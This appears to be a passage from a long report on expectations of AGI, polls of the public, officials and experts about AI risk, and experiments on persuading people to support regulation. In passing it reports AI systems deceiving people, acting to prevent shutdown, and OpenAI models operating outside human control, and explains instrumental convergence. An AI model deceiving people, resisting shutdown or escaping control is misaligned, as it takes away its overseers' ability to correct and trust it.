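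Later evidence on this argument is mixed. AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, but many people use it lightly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, surveyed people who use AI at work about tasks well suited to it. Among US adults, 26% said such a task took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's own staff. Both groups could use AI, but the staff apparently got much more out of it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

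Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies less when an AI company uses its own models. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators before it uses a model to write its training code. A thief or a rogue model doesn't have to wait for society to adopt AI either. Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic measures such as restricting who may build powerful models, but they want governments to reduce their uncertainty, for example through better reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They therefore want some of the same oversight as Kokotajlo, despite their scepticism.

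Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines will reach human-level intelligence, but not through language models. He argues that text contains little of what a child learns by watching and touching things, and that a model that only predicts the next word cannot plan. He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each word has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and under 1% for 5,000.

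The calculation assumes that a model can't detect and correct its mistakes. Today's models check their work, run programs and try again, and they have produced long proofs that Lean verified. The simple form of LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has therefore failed. His claim about the physical world has not had a comparable test, because proofs and software exist entirely as text.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long complained that neural networks are unreliable because they make things up and fail on cases unlike those in their training data. He thinks AI needs to combine neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. The verified proofs support him in one respect, since a program of that older kind checked them.

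METR's measure also shows why reliability matters. A model that succeeds at three-hour tasks 80% of the time would finish a job made up of five such tasks in a row only 33% of the time, if it had no chance to correct mistakes. But the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time has been growing quickly, so anyone who infers from today's failures that AGI is remote also needs a reason to expect this growth to stop.

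### What insiders expect

AI companies publish less of their research than they used to. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts believes that its latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies because it finds people through their publications. More than three-quarters of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Secrecy therefore keeps many of the experts who have seen the companies' models out of the surveys, as well as hiding the models from other experts.

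Insiders appear to expect much faster progress than the public does. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The staff may know more than outsiders, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees who own shares gain if others agree with them.

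Outsiders got an unusual look at Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there. METR concluded that AI development at the company, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the reaction. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion "in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

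Most people who fear such disasters still think they are more likely to be years away than months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought AI that could fully automate AI research had somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027, and that some people were overreacting. He also asked why anyone had needed to hear it from METR before believing what the companies had been saying for months. People may have doubted the companies because the companies profit from being believed.

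METR's report did not entirely solve that problem. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying competitors could use it to speed up their own research. A sceptic about the intelligence explosion complained that the report was missing too much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence.

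## Surveys of the public and of officials

Most AI researchers think AGI is possible and some decades away. Since at least 2018, Americans have told pollsters that they expect machines to match people sooner than experts do, so greater scepticism among the public does not seem to explain why legislators have felt little pressure to act.

### Early dates for human-level AI

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, asked 2,000 American adults how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was within 10, 20 and 50 years, defining it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their GovAI report, gives the median answers as 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe then combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had used for its 2016 survey of researchers. The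 public's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

Part of that 35-year gap may come from the definitions, since the researchers were asked about machines that beat people at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained much, because people had also given early dates in an earlier pilot survey that used another definition. But the pilot asked about computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", also a much lower standard than the one given to the researchers.

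A median near 50% could also mean that many people had no idea and picked a number in the middle. Some respondents were careless. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, people who failed to pick industrial robots as an example of robotics also tended to be inattentive, which Zhang and Dafoe judged by how long respondents took to complete the survey. Still, three-quarters of respondents gave high-level machine intelligence at least a 30% chance of arriving by 2028.

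In the 2026 LEAP survey, members of the public predicted a later date than experts did for AI that can reliably complete eight-hour software tasks, a narrower achievement than AGI. People who expect AGI early but one of its component skills late probably don't have a detailed picture of how AI will develop. Their early dates are good evidence that they don't dismiss AGI, but they shouldn't be used to estimate when it will arrive.

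A more recent survey described the technology in more detail, defining "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks, a concept close to AGI. The consultancy Bryson Gillette conducted it for the Future of Life Institute, questioning 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected such systems within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman AI" within five.

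In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), very few respondents thought that expert-level or superhuman AI would never exist. Asked what would happen, 75% thought that companies would develop expert-level AI and 15% thought that something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. The 23% includes people who expect governments to intervene, so fewer than 23% think superhuman AI is technically infeasible.

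Respondents had first read that Google, OpenAI and other companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI might follow within only months or weeks. This may have made early dates seem more reasonable. Even so, few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. The public seems to accept that AGI is coming but to doubt Good's intelligence explosion.

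In the same survey, just under half of respondents knew that AI can already deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to stop someone from shutting it down. Among the 24% who scored highest on questions like these, 86% thought companies would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of the lowest scorers.

Opinion about present AI systems is divided. In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 American citizens, 33% thought AI currently thinks better than the average person, 29% thought it thinks worse and 25% saw no difference. The margin of error was about four points, so neither view has a clear lead, but 58% thought AI was at least as good as the average person. More respondents favoured AI than humans on factual questions (44% to 18%), while more favoured humans on questions that need creativity (37% to 25%).

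When that poll asked respondents to compare AI with politicians, many were probably expressing a view of the politician rather than of AI. More than half said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and almost as many said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats and Republicans each rated AI higher against the other party's politicians. Respondents also rated AI against the average college professor almost exactly as they rated it against the average person, which suggests that they answered quickly.

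### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It can come from politeness, haste or having no opinion, and it makes almost any claim about AI look more popular than it is.

Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) reports an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. Some of the answers seem inconsistent. While 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", 64% thought it likely that AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that people can't control it.

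At least 25% of respondents must have called both of the first two statements likely, because 61% and 64% add up to 125%. The two views are consistent if a person expects AI to equal people at everything and then stop improving, but it is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans expect that. The first statement also contains two claims, and someone who was sure that AI will keep improving may have answered "likely" before thinking about the other claim.

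A simple model gives an idea of how much the bias could matter. Suppose that some respondents call every statement likely, that everyone else calls exactly one of the two statements likely, and that nobody is unsure. The two percentages add up to 125%, so the first group must be 25% of respondents. Taking them out leaves 36% of the public who sincerely think AI will never surpass people and 39% who sincerely think it will be able to do anything people can, so neither view would have a majority. The share who agree with everything would have to be larger if some people were unsure, and would be smaller if some sincerely expect AI to match people but never surpass them.

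Pollsters can reduce the bias toward agreement by having people choose between opposing statements. YouGov does this with a question about robots, one of the few on AI that has been repeated for years, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) explains. In an October 2023 British version, 50% thought that robots would be able to develop higher intelligence than humans, 19% thought the opposite and 18% didn't know, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023). The word "robots" may have lowered the 50% figure, since a person can doubt that a physical machine will ever be intelligent but still expect a great deal from software.

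Together these results suggest that between a fifth and a third of the public thinks machines will never surpass people. That is a much larger share than among researchers, but still a minority.

### One fear, five wordings

Polls on whether AI could wipe out humanity have produced figures from 27% to 73%. The highest is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The lowest is from a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Jain (2026), the magazine's director of political data, discussed the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. In March, YouGov asked about technology in general.

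| Source | When | View that respondents expressed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Central, on Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain, on The Argument | May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
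| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Pulse of NH, on ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to say yes to. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. YouGov's question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, yet far fewer people said yes to it. Removing the quarter of Yahoo's respondents who may agree with anything lowers its figure from 53% to 28%, close to The Argument's, although the match may be a coincidence.

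People can quote 73% to show that the public is terrified or 27% to show that it is calm. Even the lowest figure means that more than one voter in four thinks extinction is likely, and few of these voters can believe that AGI would matter little.

### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

Answers to questions about the pace of AI have been steadier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 65% around the end of May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% in a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view.

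The agreement is reassuring because the pollsters recruit people differently. NORC selects its panel at random, while YouGov weights a panel of volunteers to resemble the population. People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people, but that seems to have made little difference on this question.

The answer options did affect the rest of the results. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. In the AP-NORC poll, almost everyone gave an opinion. The share who thought the pace was about right was eight points higher than in Pew's survey, and the share who thought it was too slow was six points higher. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's surveys, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some questions about AI. If a poll leaves out this option, people who are unsure can appear to have an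 opinion.

The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed between February and September, despite the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53% in Quinnipiac's September poll, was also close to its March level. Many people had apparently made up their minds before the summer or had not followed the news. The incidents did not set off the widespread alarm about AI that Yudkowsky thought would never come.

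Most Americans also want their government to act. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, Boston 25 News reported. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. This is stronger evidence than most poll results because the question mentioned a drawback.

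Support for regulating AI crosses party lines even in Georgia, a closely contested Southern state. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters there between 7 and 15 October. Nearly seven in ten thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) national survey in February and March, 65% thought the government had done too little.

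Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which options a survey offers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. Respondents rated that proposal separately from its alternatives, so they could support both a pause and heavy regulation. A year later, Quinnipiac asked people to pick one of four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until experts can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Agreement bias and the chance to choose something milder could each explain part of the difference. Among people in the 2025 survey who work on AI, more than half supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

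CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that people would rather slow AI down than stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. But most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. A country can slow down and stay ahead only if it has a comfortable lead or its rival slows down too. In May, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly split on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act alone (49%).

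Bryson Gillette asked the most direct question about AI beyond human level in a survey of 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. The survey described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed letting companies build it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Voters who thought superintelligent AI was a fantasy would have had little reason to oppose it.

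### Belief, worry, priority and votes

A person can believe that AI is dangerous without worrying about it, worry about it without ranking it above the cost of living, and rank it highly without changing their vote. Legislators mostly notice which issues people rank highly and which change their votes. Far fewer people rank AI's dangers highly or change their vote over them than believe AI is dangerous.

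In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 70% of American adults thought AI should be regulated in roughly the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. It is reasonable to want safety rules for something you rarely worry about, as most people do with aircraft maintenance. But legislators may face no political consequences for ignoring such a wish.

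In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which amounts to more than nine in ten of those who held that belief. About 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI. The other 4% who named AI did not think extinction likely, and may have been more concerned about jobs, children or data centres.

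Some respondents who said extinction was likely may not have meant it. It is an easy thing to say, and someone who seriously expected extinction would presumably rank it above petrol prices. Others may believe it but see nothing they could do about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him, said he had no way to control where AI was going. Jain and his colleagues offered another explanation, that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives.

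Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer in the 2022 elections after the Supreme Court ended it. By that reasoning, AI could become a leading issue within weeks of a disaster. Jain's poll ended in early June, before the summer's incidents, so the 6% figure may already be out of date.

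Asking people whether a goal is important can hide how they rank it against other goals. AP-NORC let people rate any number of goals as very important, and about eight in ten gave that rating to human control of AI. They could say the same of protecting workers and growing the economy. The Argument let people choose only two issues from all of politics. Both results can be accurate, but The Argument's is a better guide to which issues could lose a politician votes.

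Voters who do put AI first may not know whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better on AI. The Democrats' victory in November is therefore weak evidence of a mandate to regulate AI. Mousicos wrote just before the election that fears about AI might influence it, but polls of opinion about AI can't show whether the issue changed anyone's vote.

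Regulation could be slow even in a country where nearly everyone believes in AGI, if voters give it low priority. A company that expects a law to cost it billions will lobby hard against it, while most of the law's supporters will never find out how their senator voted. American drug manufacturers held up regulation in much the same way in the 1930s.

### Officials who deal with national security

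Legislators and officials could disbelieve even if the public does not. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of people who might handle an AI emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published it with support from the Future of Life Institute. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the survey collected confidential answers from 111 people, including civilian officials, military officers and academic specialists. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did, and the median respondent had ten years of service.

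Among respondents, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems in 2032 or earlier, and 80% in 2035 or earlier. They expected superintelligence about five years after that. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but the forecasts they cite are a model from Kokotajlo's organisation and a public forecast for "weakly general" AI. LEAP's experts and superforecasters, who had a stricter definition, gave much later dates.

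The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Yet only one in four gave a double-digit chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050. Most of them must therefore think that AI could escape human control without causing a catastrophe, as OpenAI's models did in July. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk of catastrophe had already reached or passed the highest level they would accept.

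The 111 respondents are not representative of the American government. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and officials who dismiss AGI are unlikely to choose that work or to answer more than 70 questions about it. The survey does show that belief alone does not produce guardrails, since respondents broadly wanted them but had little confidence that institutions were ready to provide them. They said the most significant gaps in the country's defences were slow responses, legal frameworks and poor coordination, and did not blame the technology. The institute's chief executive and a retired general wrote in the foreword that these experts had largely reached the right verdict, but that this had not been enough to make institutions act.

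### What members of Congress have said

No comparable survey of Congress exists, so in January 2026 a forum writer used AI to estimate members' views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements, and then GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored how seriously each member took AGI. About 20 of more than 500 members seemed to take it seriously. They ranged from Bernie Sanders on the left to Josh Hawley on the right, with no obvious party divide. However, most of the members who expressed strong concern about extinction were Democrats. Members of both parties talked a great deal about competition with China.

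The low count of twenty members doesn't show that the rest think AGI is impossible or remote. For 151 members, Claude found no substantial statement about AI. A politician whose voters never ask about AGI has little reason to mention it, and may hold any view in private. The count could also be too high or too low, and the writer checked the quotations in the published summary but only some of the scores. One congressman was included for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could believe without expecting AGI. A search for public statements would also miss a member who had raised the subject only in a classified briefing. All of this came before the attack on Hugging Face.

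A legislator can support precautions while thinking disaster is very unlikely. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning, has argued that Congress can't ignore even a one in a thousand chance that AI ends humanity.

In the confidential survey, 87% of officials put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, while very few members of Congress had said anything similar in public. Yudkowsky's theory of embarrassment predicts this contrast, but the two groups also differ in their work, their knowledge of AI and their reasons for speaking, any of which could help explain it.

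### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected members of county, municipal and township governments in spring 2022 and spring 2023. About 500 officials answered each time. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so comparing them gives some idea of how officials' views change when a technology that most people had not seen becomes available to everyone.

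The share of officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events that year may have contributed, but the 18-point rise in support for regulation shows that officials' views can change quickly. It is also much larger than any change in the public's view of the pace of AI between February and September 2026. Perhaps a product people could try themselves persuaded them more than reports of incidents inside companies did, or perhaps most people open to persuasion had already changed their minds by 2026.

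Only 30% of the local officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Local officials don't regulate frontier models, and their answers are more than three years old. The sample did not include state legislators, who have passed some of the most important AI laws.

Republican and Democratic officials mostly agreed about what AI would do, including its effects on surveillance, misinformation and jobs. They disagreed much more about how government should respond, and Democrats were more favourable to almost every policy. Officials who expected the same harm could therefore want different laws because their views of government differed. Hatz and colleagues did not ask about AGI, so their results don't show whether the same is true of people who expect it.

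## Experiments on what changes belief and support for regulation

Testing whether disbelief weakens the demand for regulation takes an experiment rather than a poll. Researchers have to change what some randomly chosen people believe, then compare their support for regulation with everyone else's. In several such experiments on AI, researchers barely managed to change people's beliefs.

### The smoke-filled room

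Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and fire draws on a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke into a small room through a vent while people filled in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Another ten people each sat with two others whom the experimenters had told to ignore the smoke, and only one of the ten (10%) reported it.

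In a third version, three ordinary participants sat together. If each had behaved as people did when alone, someone would have reported the smoke in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually reported it in three of the eight groups (38%).

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. People who are privately unsure or worried hide it, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Embarrassment may keep the first person seated, but it isn't the only reason people stay. Those who stayed in the smoke-filled room told Latané and Darley they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suspected a truth gas meant to make them answer honestly.

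This makes it harder to tell embarrassment from disbelief. In an anonymous questionnaire, these people would have sincerely said they saw no danger, although other people's silence had helped convince them.

The public debate about AI differs from the smoke-filled room experiment because it has lasted for years, many people have loudly raised the alarm, and newspapers report polls in which most people say they are worried. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked people which of three petitions on AI and automation would attract the most signatures. Respondents, including those who had chosen the optimistic petition themselves, expected the pessimistic and balanced petitions to do far better than the optimistic one. This suggests that they did not mistake other people for enthusiasts. But the petitions were about jobs and the economy,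 so the answers don't show what people assume others think about AGI.

Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible in a small group whose members watch each other, such as a project team or a legislature. The national-security officials who answered in confidence expressed much more concern than members of Congress have in public. Testing whether pluralistic ignorance explains this difference would require asking legislators privately how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are.

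### Experts who read and argue

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about one in ten of those emailed. Two-thirds were academics. The paper defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research.

Of the experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 43% that people exaggerate catastrophic risks, and 35% that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. These views tended to go together. Experts who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think we could always turn them off. Yet 77% of the experts thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least some of those who considered AGI too far away to worry about must have shared that view.

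Many of the experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew less about it were more likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

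The evidence for that is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: an essay by Russell on AI that pursues the wrong goals, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

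Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. If the changes in ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, Field would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. His result is good evidence that a few minutes' reading doesn't convert experts, but he could easily have missed a smaller effect. Some readers understood the argument and rejected it, including one who objected that if trends predicted the future, he would be very rich from the stock market.

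Much longer discussions didn't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (March 2024) describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups spent many hours reading new material and debating each other, but neither moved substantially towards the other. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

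The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help. On average, they expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point. An evaluator needs access to the models to reach such a conclusion, so a secretive company could also be withholding the evidence that sceptics say would change their views.

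The two groups were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Their disagreement was largely about when such harm might happen.

Twenty-two people are too few to represent experts in general, and the institute had chosen them because they disagreed. People without settled views may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin raised objections. The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from about 51% to 57%.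 Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

That is weak evidence of persuasion, because there was no comparison group and the audience had chosen to come. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. Even so, 61% gave the same answer as before.

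### Telling people that AI will come soon

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people who neglect AI because it seems remote would become more concerned if told it was coming soon. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran it in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 and replace workers in many professions. A control group got no date. Earlier dates generally didn't increase worry about job losses, or support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. Taken together, the three groups given a date were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but they did not want different policies.

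Of the groups compared separately with the control group, only the one given the 2060 forecast was significantly more worried. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang thought this date might have seemed more credible than an imminent one. The forecasts also did little to change when people expected jobs to disappear.

That limits what the experiment can show about disbelief. If participants didn't accept that transformative AI was two years away, we can't tell from their answers what they would want if they did. The policies were also mostly remedies for unemployment, and someone newly convinced that AGI was imminent might care more about inspecting AI companies than about retraining. If the four groups were about equal in size and half of people supported a policy, the experiment would often have missed a difference of less than eight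 percentage points between two groups.

### Letting people see what AI can do

A demonstration of AI might persuade people who distrust forecasts. Support for regulation among local officials rose sharply after ChatGPT came out, but officials were not randomly assigned to see it, so its release may not have caused the rise. Experiments that control who sees a demonstration have had mixed results.

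In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomly gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults generative AI to use on a set of tasks. These people did not feel more at risk than those who worked without it, and they became more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy. Experience of AI may therefore lead to political demands even when it does not make people more afraid.

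Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers for online tasks assigned by either an algorithm or a human manager. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that having an algorithm as a boss made little difference to workers' views on using AI in government decisions, while reading about AI changed them. As part of the job, some workers sorted experts' comments on the benefits or the dangers of AI, while others sorted comments about fashion. Those who read about AI moved toward the views in the comments, even when these contradicted their earlier opinions, and the change was still there days later. The experiment measured support for government use of AI, which a person could oppose without wanting new rules for AI companies.

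In what was probably the most direct demonstration, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution, according to a summary by Battiston and colleagues.

These studies are few and differ in their demonstrations and outcomes, so they provide limited evidence on whether seeing AI's abilities makes people want regulation. None could show people AGI or a model that a company has not released. A larger experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, began in June 2026. It randomly assigns people to one of three video conditions and measures their support for AI regulation specifically.

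### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, as some critics argue. If they did, efforts to overcome disbelief in AGI could weaken support for regulating the AI in use today. The study consisted of three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Two included only Americans, and the third also included British participants. People read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

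The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophes by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured this. Across the three experiments, the headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause these harms rose by 0.18 points.

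One result in the second experiment suggested that reading about catastrophe might distract people from present harms. Those who had read about catastrophe rated the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear again in the third and largest experiment.

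These experiments don't test every form of the critics' argument, because a person can rate both kinds of danger as high as she likes, but officials' time and newspaper space are limited. Warnings about extinction could still take up that time or space even if readers go on caring about both dangers. For example, a legislative committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction can't also use it to discuss biased hiring software.

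Campaigners have a different reason to prefer present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so independent replication would be useful. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) recommends making the case for safeguards by starting with present problems, moving on to the attack on Hugging Face and then to future catastrophes, and ending with what government should do. The recommendation is based on focus groups held that summer, in which liberal and conservative men and women turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. The groups were not a randomised experiment, so they can't show whether the recommended order works better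 than another, or whether the messages changed anyone's view of regulation.

### From opinions to petitions

Battiston and colleagues also examined whether people would act on their opinions. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either nothing or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, so they paid more attention than most people pay to a speech. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

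| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Among those who had read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that to about 71% but didn't make people significantly more willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement also increased demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one of the petitions, and about 3% actually did.

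Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why political parties say little about AI. A politician who raises the subject may persuade voters that something should be done without gaining any activists. That could delay regulation even if voters and politicians both took AI seriously.

Messages can also reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that telling Americans about AI's environmental benefits made them less supportive of regulating AI and more supportive of subsidies for adopting it. AI companies have an obvious interest in sending such messages.

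About two months after the petition experiment, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on their policy preferences. With that many participants, they would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's effect if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed it if only half remained. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened in the meantime, and may have outweighed the influence of a few paragraphs about AI.

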